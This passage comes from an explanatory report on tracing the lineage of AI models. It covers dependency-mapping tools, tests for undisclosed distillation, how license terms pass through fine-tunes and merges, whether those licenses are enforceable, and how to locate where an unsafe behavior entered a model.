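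Dependencies that don't involve shared weights are far more common than those that do. In the widest count by Adhikesaven and colleagues, only 28 of 1,654 verified dependencies, under 2%, involved deriving a model from another model's weights. Another 350 were operations on training data, such as generating or filtering it. Most of the rest connected a model to a dataset that its developers used for training or evaluation.

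### How ModSleuth works

Adhikesaven and colleagues built a program called ModSleuth to find these links. It identifies what a model depends on from the model's public documentation, and it runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

ModSleuth begins by gathering official sources, including technical reports, model and dataset cards, code repositories and release announcements. It then lists the models and datasets they mention and tries to match each name to a particular model or dataset. This can be difficult. A report may refer to "Olmo 3 32B" when the code names a specific version. Only metadata in another repository shows that the dataset infiwebmath-3plus derives from FineMath. If the evidence doesn't identify the version, ModSleuth records what is known, such as the family and size, and leaves the rest open.

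Once ModSleuth has resolved the names, it rereads the sources and builds links between artifacts. Each link needs a description of what happened, and the program rejects links without a supporting source. It flags contradictions between sources for a separate check and passes any that the check doesn't resolve to a person. Then it repeats the process for each model or dataset it has found. For example, if a report mentions a system for extracting text from PDFs, ModSleuth looks for that system's training data.

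The program distinguishes direct dependencies, which affect a model's training or weights, from indirect ones, which only guide its developers' decisions. Parents, data generators and filters are direct dependencies, and so is anything that directly affected one of them. Indirect dependencies include a borrowed training recipe or a model used only to evaluate a finished product. Ordinary citations and performance comparisons don't count as dependencies.

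Whether a dependency is direct or indirect depends on how developers used a model, not on what kind of model it is. Qwen3-32B's scores affected Olmo 3's training, so by this definition the dependency is direct. It would have been indirect if Ai2 had used the same scores only to report how well the finished model performed. A direct dependency isn't necessarily important. ModSleuth counts a benchmark as a direct dependency even if developers only removed its questions from their training data, because the removal changed the data.

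### What it found, and how reliably

Adhikesaven and colleagues tested ModSleuth on four unusually well-documented releases and counted 1,060 verified dependencies. Nemotron 3 Super had 613, Olmo 3 had 305, Hugging Face's SmolLM3 had 98 and Ai2's research assistant DR Tulu had 44. The broader total of 1,654 also includes relevant links ModSleuth found while investigating other artifacts. These are counts of links, so a model used at several stages can appear more than once.

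| Model | Known ancestors, including datasets | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 465 | 5 hops |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 409 | 8 hops |
| Olmo 3 Base | 181 | 4 hops |
| SmolLM3 Base | 78 | 3 hops |
| DR Tulu | 17 | 2 hops |

Between 75% and 82% of each release's dependencies came from outside the organization that made it. The evidence was also scattered across sources. In the full graph, which includes many artifacts that aren't ancestors of the four releases, 23.5% of links had support only in training code and 30.5% only in technical reports. Hugging Face cards could have supported at most about 40% of links, so someone who read only the cards would have missed most of the links.

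ModSleuth's accuracy is hard to judge because no complete list of links exists to compare its results with. Adhikesaven and colleagues tried to make one by hand, but after many hours on a single model it was still far from exhaustive. Instead, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check the evidence for each proposed link and counted only those it judged verified. They don't report the share it rejected, so ModSleuth's precision is unknown, and nobody can calculate its recall without a complete list. They also acknowledge that using Claude for both finding and checking links could lead to the same mistakes in both steps.

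OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro found 314 verified links from a single prompt, the most of any rival but less than a third of ModSleuth's 1,060. But ModSleuth divided the work among many separate jobs, and Adhikesaven and colleagues don't report its running time or cost. They also didn't test an expert guiding a general-purpose agent, which might narrow the gap. For DR Tulu, GPT-5.5 Pro found 46 links, two more than ModSleuth, so a good prompt may be enough for a model with a short documented history.

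### From SmolLM3 back to Llama

One of the most useful chains concerns SmolLM3's math data. SmolLM3's card lists FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, as a source of training data. FineMath's card describes how a classifier selected the pages. The classifier's own card shows that its developers trained it on ratings of educational value from Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The full chain is therefore:

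Llama-3-70B-Instruct → ratings → classifier → FineMath → SmolLM3

The classifier learned from Llama's ratings which pages to keep, and SmolLM3 was trained on those pages. Neither Llama's weights nor any text it wrote reached SmolLM3 by this route. SmolLM3's card doesn't name Llama as a source, so a reader would have no obvious reason to check Llama's license. That license restricts using Llama's outputs to improve other language models, but whether the restriction applies here is an open legal question.

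This chain is convincing because the developers documented each step. The evidence for a second chain, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to DR Tulu, is weaker. An appendix to DR Tulu's paper mentions training data from Ai2's ScholarQA system, whose code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. But someone may have changed that default for the run that produced the data, so confirming the link would require a record of that run.

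A dataset's name can also suggest an influence that wasn't there. Ai2 used NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron data in Olmo 3, but kept only the reasoning examples that came from DeepSeek and Qwen models and that Llama had no part in producing. An investigator who recorded the dataset but not the filtering might wrongly conclude that Olmo 3 had learned from Llama's reasoning.

### Why disclosing less looks better

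ModSleuth's main limitation is that it can find only declared dependencies. Ai2 appears to have hundreds because it documents its work thoroughly. A company that publishes nothing about its training data would appear to have none, so a buyer who preferred the model with the shorter list would be rewarding the company that disclosed less.

The problem also affects open models. Olmo 3's developers disclosed their use of Qwen3-32B, but Alibaba has disclosed less about how it trained Qwen, so it may not be possible to trace the lineage any further back. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that Qwen models had directly shaped 167 other artifacts, and any undisclosed influence on Qwen could have reached many of them.

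Adhikesaven and colleagues rightly describe their graph as a lower bound and warn against comparing models by their number of dependencies. Lineage records would be more useful if they marked where documentation ends, so that readers could distinguish a model with no upstream sources from one whose developer hadn't named its sources.

### Testing for undisclosed distillation

Some accusations of distillation rest on account records held by the teacher model's developer. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that Chinese AI companies had trained models on Claude's outputs. *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude* (Rowe, 2026) reports that Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Such records are good evidence that somebody collected the outputs, but not of what the collector did with them, and outsiders usually can't inspect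 the records.

These disputes have continued with little public evidence. In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba. An expert quoted in China's state-run Global Times replied that distillation is a widely used technique (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). That is true, but it doesn't address whether Alibaba used Claude. In July, researchers said US claims that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 lacked evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

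#### Comparing a model with its earlier version

A distilled model should be better at predicting its teacher's text, but some text is easy for any model to predict. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, correct for this by using an earlier version of the suspect model as a reference. They collect answers from each possible teacher and calculate

score = reference's prediction error − suspect's prediction error

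Suppose the reference has an error of 1.4 on T's text and 0.9 on a second candidate's text, while the suspect has errors of 1.0 and 0.8. T is more likely to be the teacher because the suspect improves on the reference by more on T's text (0.4 compared with 0.1), even though the suspect's error is lower on the second candidate's text.

The method identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 models that Rawat and colleagues distilled themselves. It also identified DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for seven models that other developers had openly distilled from it. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to make the teacher identifiable. But when the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, accuracy on the seven models fell to zero. This is a serious limitation because many commercial models don't show their full reasoning.

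Finding the right teacher on a list is also easier than establishing that distillation took place. Rawat and colleagues tested for distillation by checking whether the top candidate was far enough ahead of the second. A cutoff chosen on their own models was right in 85.5% of cases with those models but in only 53.6% of cases with real-world models. When they set the cutoff without examples from the teacher in question, accuracy on their own models was 60.5%. When they then removed the true teacher from the list, the test wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases.

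The p-values in the identification tests, some below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, can be misleading. They rule out a random ranking of the candidates, but the real teacher could still be a similar model missing from the list, or the suspect model could have learned from a student of the supposed teacher.

Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to models whose history is disputed or unknown. DeepSeek-R1 ranked first as a possible teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which is consistent with the release dates. OpenAI's o1 and an earlier QwQ model ranked near the top as possible teachers of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers, one of whom works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the study, treat these results as preliminary because real models may have several teachers and the candidates may have learned from one another. The results justify further investigation, but they are too weak to support an accusation.

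#### Training models for comparison

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, estimate the false-positive rate by training two groups of comparison models, one on the teacher's reasoning and the other on reference answers. They add up evidence from 500 questions and check whether the suspect model resembles the teacher more closely than any model in the second group does. With 50 models in each group, the test separated distilled from independent models perfectly. It also detected models trained on paraphrases of the teacher's reasoning, although less clearly.

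The lowest p-value the test can give is 1/(M + 1), where M is the number of comparison models in each group. With 50 models that is about 0.02, and reaching 0.001 would take 999 in each group, which would be extremely expensive for large models. The auditor also needs the questions the suspect's developer sent to the teacher and has to assume a similar training procedure. The independent models learned from reference answers rather than another teacher's reasoning, so the study doesn't show how often the test would attribute a model to the wrong teacher.

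#### Watermarks in the teacher's text

The strongest evidence of distillation comes from watermarks in the teacher model's text. A watermark uses a secret key to influence the choice between plausible next words, leaving a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. A student model trained on enough of this text can pick up the pattern. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that students learned just as well from watermarked text, so the person training a student is unlikely to detect the watermark from the student's performance.

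In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) test for a particular watermark key using only the suspect model's answers. They calculate how those answers would change the weights of a small, fixed model if it trained on them. After removing the changes that ordinary models' answers also produce, they compare what remains with the changes produced by text watermarked with the real key and with each of 999 decoy keys. If the suspect model never learned from text with the real key, that key has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

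Among 1,200 students distilled on math problems, the test detected 79% with the easiest watermark setting and 45% with the hardest, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. An older method detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. Quantization, pruning and reinforcement learning did not remove the signal, but further training on unwatermarked text could weaken it. Distillation therefore leaves a trace in the student's weights, although comparing them with the teacher's weights would not reveal it.

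A positive result is much better evidence than a general similarity in style because it depends on a secret key. But it doesn't show who collected the text, since the student's developer might have obtained it from a public dataset. A watermark also can't reveal distillation from text generated before the provider introduced it. According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026.

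A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, partly because the signal may appear in only one subject. In *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), researchers planted a fingerprint in a teacher's answers to math problems. When math made up 5% of a student's training data, the fingerprint appeared in 57 of 100 math answers and in none of 100 answers to general questions. The false alarm rate also needs to be checked in realistic conditions. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) found that its detector flagged students trained on unwatermarked text slightly more often than the intended 1% of the time.

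An investigator could use B's parent, A, as the reference when testing whether B learned from T. But if T's owner hides its reasoning and doesn't watermark its text, the available tests would probably be inconclusive. Testing Q would be harder still. Rawat and colleagues studied only models that had a single teacher and whose last training stage was distillation, so their results don't show whether the signal from T would survive a merge with C.

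### Where a trace should stop

Even with incomplete disclosure, a full record of Nemotron 3 Super would have at least 465 entries, so any practical trace needs a rule for when to stop. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) traced the ancestry of training datasets with a program that stopped when a dataset had no identifiable source or dated from before 2020. Starting from 83 popular datasets, it reached 430 datasets connected by 971 links.

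The date limit makes sense for studying the influence of language models, because few older datasets would contain text they generated, but it is less suitable for checking licenses, since an older dataset can still have binding terms.

Limiting a trace to a fixed number of hops would be simple but could easily miss important influences. SmolLM3's connection to Llama is three hops back if the ratings don't count as a separate artifact, so a two-hop limit would miss it. In another example, from Li, Shang and colleagues, the training dataset Caco-1.3M contains nearly 38% of the questions in Omni-Math, a math benchmark, although its developers never added the benchmark themselves. The questions came from datasets further upstream, and a model trained on them could get misleadingly high scores on the benchmark.

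A better rule would depend on the type of link. Weights are worth tracing to the root, because these chains are relatively short and any model in them could have passed on behavior or license terms. Direct data dependencies are also worth tracing fully where possible, since models can transmit traits through the text they generate. That trace can end at material no model helped produce or select, or where the documentation runs out, as long as the record notes the gap. For indirect dependencies, one hop is normally enough unless an investigator is checking an evaluation, for instance because the judge might share ancestry with the model it graded.

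If each developer lists the immediate sources of its own model or dataset, software can join the lists into a longer history, so no single developer has to write out hundreds of entries. The lists need exact versions because datasets change too. After training one Olmo 3 model, Ai2 altered the data published for reproducing it, replacing some documents with a removal notice. Someone who downloads that dataset today will not get exactly what the model learned from.

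Under this rule, Q's record would include M, B, C and A, along with T if B's developer had disclosed it. If A's developer had published nothing about A's training data, the record would list that data as unknown and stop there.

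## Working out which license terms still apply

A license is a rights holder's permission to use, copy or change a work, usually on certain conditions. Once an investigator has listed Q's ancestors, the next task is to find out whose conditions still apply to Q. The license on Q's own page isn't enough to determine this, because the stranger who uploaded Q couldn't give away rights that belong to the developers of A, B and C.

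### The terms a derived model can inherit

The table sorts these conditions roughly as *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts the licenses in its audit.

| Kind of term | Examples | What it requires of someone who shares a derived model |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT, Apache 2.0, BSD | Keep the license text and copyright notices |
| Copyleft | GPL | Release the derived model under the same license, with its source |
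| Share-alike | CC BY-SA | Use the same license or a compatible one |
| Use restrictions | OpenRAIL, Llama, Gemma 2 | Pass on a list of prohibited uses |
| Naming duty | Llama 3.1, Kimi K2.5 | Include or display the parent's name |
| Noncommercial | CC BY-NC, Qwen Research License | Keep the model out of commercial use |
| No derivatives | CC BY-ND | Do not share modified versions at all |

One license can combine several kinds of terms. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), distributors of models derived from Llama 3.1 must follow naming, attribution and acceptable-use terms, while distributors of Gemma 2 derivatives must comply with Google's notices and use restrictions. The Llama 3.1 license requires the derived model's name to begin with "Llama". The license of Kimi K2.5, the model in the Cursor dispute, imposes its naming duty only on large commercial products.

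A model family's name doesn't reliably indicate the license, so an investigator has to look up the exact model. According to the same paper, the Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights have the Apache 2.0 license, but the 3-billion version has a noncommercial research license. Apache 2.0 covers the code Google released for Gemma 2 but not the weights.

Permissive licenses are the most common kind, covering 61.4% of the top 500 models according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). They can't contain use restrictions, because the standard definition of open source forbids discrimination against any field of use. So if a developer fine-tunes a Llama model and labels the result Apache 2.0, the label wrongly implies that the model has no use restrictions.

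The Llama 3 license may add to this confusion. As quoted in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024), it gives people ownership of the modifications they create, subject to Meta's ownership of the original. Owning the changes doesn't give a fine-tuner control over the parent's weights, which make up most of the fine-tuned model, but a fine-tuner could easily read the license as permission to choose any license for the result.

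### Collecting and combining the terms

The investigator should first collect the license of every ancestor model, back to the root. They should save the full text that applied to the version the developer copied, since a later version may have different terms, as happened with DeepSeek V3. Training datasets should go on a separate list because their terms are less certain to apply to the model. If the investigator finds no license for an ancestor, they should record "none found" rather than assume a permissive one.

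The next step is to find out which terms pass down to which models. A license may count fine-tunes and merges as derived models, and it may or may not cover models trained on the parent's outputs. Adhikesaven and colleagues note that Llama 3's restriction on using "any output or results of the Llama Materials" to improve other models exempts Llama 3 and its derivatives. Text generated by Llama 3 could therefore be acceptable for training a fine-tune of Llama 3 but forbidden for a fine-tune of Qwen.

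The investigator then combines the terms that do pass down:

permitted uses = the uses that every inherited license permits

duties = all the duties that any inherited license imposes

The last step is to look for conflicts, which Jewitt and colleagues define as one license requiring something that another prohibits. If one parent model's license permits commercial use and the other's doesn't, the licenses don't conflict in this sense, because the merged model's creator can obey both by choosing noncommercial terms. They would conflict if one required the creator to add use restrictions and the other prohibited any additions.

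A merge called NeuralLLaMa-3-8b-DT-v0.1 seems to have inherited conflicting license terms. Its page names only three parents, but *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) traced it to 19 ancestors. The root model has Meta's Llama 3 license, one fine-tune has a noncommercial license, and another has a noncommercial share-alike license (CC BY-NC-SA 4.0). The share-alike license doesn't allow extra restrictions on derived works, but Meta's license requires them, so no single license for the merge would satisfy both. The developer who put a share-alike license on a Llama 3 fine-tune is presumably at fault, but everyone who merged that model afterward inherited the conflict.

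A merge's creator can avoid inheriting restrictive license terms by checking licenses before choosing the parents. Sakana AI released its EvoLLM-JP merge for noncommercial research only, because one parent, WizardMath-7B-V1.1, had that restriction. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) describes how the company then ran the same search using only parents with MIT or Apache 2.0 licenses. The new merge performed about as well, and Sakana could release it under Apache 2.0.

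### M and Q with noncommercial training data

Suppose A's license requires anyone who shares a derived model to pass on its use restrictions. B's and C's developers both did so, but C's developer fine-tuned C on a dataset with a noncommercial license and didn't mention that limit on C's model card.

A's restrictions reach M through both B and C, so M's creator must pass them on. M's mix of 60% B and 40% C doesn't matter, because A's license doesn't weaken in proportion to a share of the weights. Q is a rounded copy of M, and rounding doesn't remove any of the terms. If the stranger labeled Q "MIT", the label is wrong, and a user who relied on it in good faith would still lack the permission it seems to grant.

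The noncommercial limit is harder to assess, because the license covers the data, not C itself. In the United States, much depends on whether training on the data was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. If it was, C's developer didn't need the dataset's license under copyright law, although a contract accepted to get the data might still apply. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two rulings from 2025. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the court sided with Meta on fair use, based on the evidence before it. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the court rejected the defense in a case where the new product arguably competed with the source.

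An investigator should therefore record the noncommercial limit as possibly binding on C, M and Q. A business that wants certainty would need permission from the dataset's owner, or a new merge in which a different model replaces C. Changing the label on M wouldn't be enough. The position would be clearer if C's developer had released C itself under noncommercial terms, since M's creator copied C's weights and would have needed that license to do so.

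### What happens to licenses at each step

Several teams have compared the licenses of linked models on a large scale. Han and colleagues applied eight automatic rules to 908,449 Hugging Face models with declared relatives and flagged 55.46% of them. Most were flagged for missing, unknown or inconsistent license information, which affected 50.6% of all the models. Another rule flagged 13.2% for losing restrictive terms that an ancestor's license imposed.

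| Operation | Parents with no license | Derived models with no license | Restrictive license replaced with a permissive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 4.49% | 56.67% | 1.59% |
| Fine-tuning | 10.22% | 25.92% | 8.05% |
| Quantization | 21.96% | 29.73% | 4.06% |
| Merge | 35.86% | 62.50% | 3.03% |

Adapters most often lose the license altogether, but their parent models are usually easy to find. Fine-tuners are the most likely to substitute a permissive license. Han and colleagues suggest that developers who have spent money and private data on training may believe they have made an independent work. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

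*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* describes a program trained to predict missing licenses from models' configuration files and tags. Its predictions more than doubled the number of license chains that could be traced, from 60,965 to 131,356, but the share of license patterns with an incompatibility rose only from 34.8% to 36.8%. The most common problem was a noncommercial license followed by one that allows commercial use. The predictions are useful for statistics, but they don't give anyone permission to use a model, because they only estimate what the uploader would have declared.

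#### From models to applications

In their 2025 audit, Jewitt and colleagues followed models from Hugging Face into software on GitHub. They took 9,112 models with more than 20 likes, searched for Python files that named them, and analyzed the code's structure to confirm that it loaded the model. Then they compared the licenses with a rule engine called LicenseRec, which covers almost 200 license clauses.

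The engine found license conflicts in 35.5% of the links between models and repositories (128,568 of 362,424). In about 97% of the conflicts, the application had a permissive license although the model's license was restrictive. Most of these conflicts involved licenses written for machine-learning models, such as OpenRAIL and Llama.

This figure depends heavily on the rules used. Under the European Union's compatibility table, only 3.2% of links were in conflict, because the table doesn't cover the special licenses for models. LicenseRec assumes that an application must include the model's original terms, which is reasonable if the application comes with the weights. But an application's MIT license may cover only its own code, and many programs download the model from the hub when they run. In those cases the developer may not have distributed the model at all, so a good number of the 128,568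 conflicts may not be breaches.

For 86.4% of the conflicts, the engine could recommend at least one license category that would satisfy the upstream terms. Developers could fix these conflicts by choosing a different license, but the figure doesn't measure how many would. To fix the other 13.6%, they would have to replace the model.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. Special machine-learning licenses were kept in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application, and 77.9% of those steps ended in a permissive license. For example, of the 321 applications with a known license that used the code-writing model StarCoder, 314 had dropped its license category. Permissive licenses were kept through the whole chain 95.1% of the time.

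They also found that 62.3% of the chains included a dataset, model or application with no declared license. This is probably an overestimate, because the researchers counted the label "other", which uploaders use for custom licenses, as no declared license. Some of these models had terms that the researchers didn't read. The sample is also unusual, since only the 7.1% of models on the hub that declare their training data could appear in such a chain.

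#### Permissive labels without a license

A model with a permissive label may lack the license text and copyright notice. For their permissive-washing audit, Jewitt and colleagues checked the files of 4,077 models labeled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD, all from chains in which the dataset and application were also permissive. Only 4.2% of the models had the full license text, and 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Of the 16,408 applications, 74.2% had both. Large organizations did no better than others on the hub. Only seven of 462 models and datasets from 15 of the best-known organizations had both.

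For the few models with complete documents, the researchers then checked whether applications preserved the copyright notice. In 2,104 links, they found it in only 121 applications (5.75%). They searched for the exact wording after removing punctuation, so they would have missed an acknowledgment in different words.

Missing license files matter less for a root model than for a derived one. A company that labels its own model "MIT" evidently means to let people use it, and it can't breach its own license by forgetting to attach the text. A developer who copies someone else's MIT-licensed model and deletes the notice does breach the license. But if the original never included a notice, the developer has nothing to preserve. The audit's low figures count all these cases together.

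### How quickly restrictions disappear from view

The audits above mostly compare neighboring steps, but Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied longer chains in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*. They collected 2,142,823 model repositories from Hugging Face in October 2025 and extracted 1,033,781 derivation links from metadata and model cards. A program searched each license for prohibitions on harmful uses such as surveillance, malware or election interference. In a test on 200 license texts labeled by a person and a language model, 96% of the licenses it flagged had such restrictions, and it found 91% of the licenses that had them.

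Xu and colleagues started from root models with use restrictions and checked how many descendants still showed any. The share falls by half about every 1.31 hops:

share remaining after h hops ≈ 0.5^(h / 1.31)

This curve gives 59% after one hop, 35% after two and 20% after three. It fits the data closely, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit). Q is three hops from A, so by this estimate a model in Q's position has about a one-in-five chance of still displaying A's restrictions.

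#### The depth limit

Xu and colleagues also measured the share of models whose status an auditor could determine from public documents. They sorted the 133,812 descendants within ten hops of 1,916 restricted roots into four groups.

| Group | Meaning | Auditable? |
|---|---|---|
| Decidable | The model and its ancestors have clear enough licenses | Yes |
| Inconsistent | The model has a permissive license, but an ancestor's OpenRAIL terms should have passed down | Yes |
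| Missing | The model has no recognized license of its own | No |
| Ambiguous | An ancestor's license is missing, or the parents of a merge disagree and the page doesn't resolve it | No |

The auditable share was only 38% after one hop, rose above 50% at some points between two and four hops, then fell to 26% at six and 9% at seven. The rise may be due to the kinds of models at each depth. Very many adapters and quantized copies are one hop from a popular root, often with no license and no descendants. Models that other people build on are probably better documented.

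Xu and colleagues define the "governance horizon" as the depth at which the auditable share drops to 20% or less, and they put it at seven hops. With a cutoff of 30% the horizon is six hops, and with 40% it is one.

The classification is also strict. It counts a model with no license as undecidable even if the page names a parent with clear terms. By the stated rules, a GPL or noncommercial license that doesn't list harmful uses also counts as missing, because it is neither permissive nor a use restriction. An investigator who has reconstructed a model's ancestry can read the root's license directly, even if later developers didn't repeat it. The horizon is therefore a limit on what someone can learn from the labels, and a good lineage record would extend it.

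#### Merges with mixed licenses

Xu and colleagues also examined 3,304 merges with at least one restricted parent. Creators chose a permissive license for 4.5% of merges in which every parent with a known license was restricted, and for 6.6% of merges with both restricted and unrestricted parents. The difference of 2.1 percentage points is barely statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.7).

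Matching merges by number of parents, family size and rate of missing licenses gave a similar difference of 2.3 points. But the matching made the groups less alike in age, so changing habits on the hub might explain part of the difference. Mixed parents seem to encourage permissive labels only slightly, and over 90% of creators in both groups either kept some restriction or declared no recognized permissive license.

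#### The comparison with PyPI

To see whether all open ecosystems lose restrictions this way, Xu and colleagues started from GPL-type packages in PyPI, the main public collection of Python software packages. They scored the licenses of packages that depend on these from 0 (permissive) to 1 (strong copyleft). The average fell from 1.00 to 0.53 after one dependency hop and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 through the fifth. It appears to rise at the sixth hop, but that figure is based on only 80 packages.

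Xu and colleagues conclude that the collapse on Hugging Face is specific to models, because software packages list their dependencies in machine-readable form. The comparison only modestly supports this. It measures how restrictive the licenses are, not whether an auditor can determine them, and it leaves out packages with no identifiable license. The loss over the first hop is larger on PyPI than in the fitted curve for models. The later plateau might reflect how common copyleft licenses are among those packages overall, rather than terms passing from one package to the next.

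### Simulated rules for a hub

Xu and colleagues used their data to simulate three rules a hub could impose to get better license information. Under the first, a model with no license gets the strictest terms found among its ancestors. Under the second, it gets its ancestors' terms only if all those terms match. The third, mandatory declaration, works like the first but also gives a restrictive license to any model whose ancestors have no declared license. The table shows the average horizon, in hops, over 500 runs, each with a different random selection of models.

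| Share of missing licenses the hub acts on | Strictest ancestor | Ancestors must agree | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 8.4 | 19.8 |
| 100% | Over 30 | Over 30 | Over 30 |

Partial enforcement achieves little because a single ancestor with no license makes all its descendants ambiguous. If a model has four such ancestors and the hub fixes half of all missing licenses at random, the chance that it fixes all four is 0.5⁴, or 6%. If it fixes 75%, the chance is 32%. The results at 75% varied widely, from 7 hops to more than 30, depending on which models the hub fixed.

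Even a strictly enforced inheritance rule fails if nobody in a model's ancestry declared a license, because the hub has nothing to copy. Merging such a model with a well-documented one also leaves the merged model's license terms unclear. Requiring uploaders to declare a license fills these gaps, so it helps even when enforcement is incomplete.

The horizon passes 30 hops under all three rules at full enforcement. This doesn't show that inheritance is enough, because Xu and colleagues measured the horizon only among descendants of restricted roots, and these descendants always have at least one ancestor with terms to inherit. A family with no declared license anywhere would remain undecidable under the first two rules and wouldn't appear in the result.

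Under mandatory declaration, the hub's default license would give a model a definite status that could still be wrong, which the simulation can't show. The label would be too strict if the real rights holder never imposed any restrictions, and too permissive if the holder reserved all rights. The simulation also assumes that the hub has a record of each model's parents. Q has no declared parent, so an inheritance rule would have no terms to apply to it. Requiring the stranger to pick a license might simply produce another "MIT" label. Xu and colleagues themselves argue that disclosure rules need support from records that stay attached to the model.

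### Missing evidence and actual breach

Most of the models these audits flagged have incomplete records. A blank license field doesn't show that the uploader violated any terms, since the parent's license may have been permissive or the uploader may have attached the license as a file. A blank field also doesn't cancel the parent's terms.

A permissive label on a descendant of a restricted model is stronger evidence, but it can have innocent explanations. The developer may have a private agreement with the parent's owner, as Cursor said it did, or may have started from a version with a different license, as may have been the case with Rakuten's model. The lineage data could also be wrong. Xu and colleagues estimate that about 6% of the links they extracted point to the wrong parent.

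To establish a breach, an investigator has to identify the license that covered the copied version and show that the developer did something the license regulates. Many duties apply only when someone distributes the model, so private use may not trigger them. The investigator also has to rule out any other permission, usually by asking the rights holder. In Q's case, the strongest evidence would be a confirmed match between Q's weights and M's, along with A's license and a copy of Q's page as the stranger published it. Even then, the complaint would have legal force only if A's license is enforceable.

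### Whether model licenses are enforceable

Open-source licenses are normally enforced through copyright. Copying a protected work is infringement unless the owner permits it, and that permission depends on following the license. It is unclear whether this applies to model weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, from August 2026, reports that there is no settled precedent on whether copyright protects them.

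Henderson and Lemley think US copyright law probably doesn't protect model weights. Copyright requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office looks for "creative control" over the work. Developers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of individual weights. Weights also serve a function, and copyright doesn't protect a procedure or method of operation.

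The best argument that copyright protects model weights is an analogy to software. Courts treat an exact copy of a compiled program as infringement, even though hardly anyone can read its ones and zeros, and people who download a model likewise copy the whole file. Henderson and Lemley reply that compiled code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. They also doubt that weights count as a compilation of the training data, because developers mostly gather and filter that data automatically and often don't own it. Their reasoning is persuasive for a large model trained on web text, but weaker for a small fine-tune on examples that the developer wrote or selected by hand.

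If copyright doesn't apply, a developer can still try to enforce the license as a contract, but a contract binds only people who agreed to it. Anyone who downloads Llama from Meta's official repository has to accept Meta's terms. Henderson and Lemley point out that people regularly upload copies elsewhere with the terms changed or missing, and people who download those copies haven't agreed to Meta's terms. Some US courts also reject contract claims that would in effect create a copyright where the law provides none. Terms against harmful uses have a better chance in court than terms against building competing models.

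Courts have enforced open-source licenses. Jewitt and colleagues cite the US case *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, which treated license conditions as enforceable under copyright, and a French appeal court's award of substantial damages in 2024 for violations of the GPL. But both cases involved software that people had written, so they don't settle whether licenses on model weights are enforceable. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) argues that private companies will probably obey use restrictions even if enforceability is uncertain, because of the legal risk. That is likely true of companies with lawyers, but much less so of anonymous uploaders. When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024, no model developer had sued for damages or a court order to enforce such terms.

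The audits' warnings about missing licenses are based on the assumption that a model with no license has all rights reserved. If copyright doesn't cover weights, there may be no rights to reserve, and such a model would be safer to use than the warnings suggest.

Whether A's weights have copyright protection determines whom A's developer could sue over Q. If they do, the developer could act against anyone who copies Q without following A's license, including people who have never heard of A. If they don't, the main targets would be B's and C's developers, if they accepted A's terms when they downloaded it. The stranger probably accepted no terms, and neither did Q's users. The owner of C's noncommercial dataset would have an even harder case against Q's users, because the owner would first have to show that the dataset's license extends to a model trained on the data.

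## Deciding whether a behavior was inherited or added

Suppose the model Q gives dangerous answers to requests that a well-behaved model would refuse. To find out which step introduced this behavior, an investigator runs the same test on Q and each of its relatives and looks for the point where the results change.

### Running the same test on every relative

The investigator first tries to reproduce the behavior in Q, using the exact prompt from the incident, the same software settings and the same system prompt (the standing instructions an operator places before a user's message). If the behavior does not appear, its cause may lie outside Q's weights, for example in the operator's instructions.

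One bad answer is too little to compare, so the investigator then writes several hundred similar prompts. These should be new, because a set of only prompts that Q failed will make Q look worse than its relatives. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) shows how misleading a first set of prompts can be. On 200 prompts, a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B complied with harmful requests much more often than the original did, but on 400 new prompts the difference was only 3.8 percentage points, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

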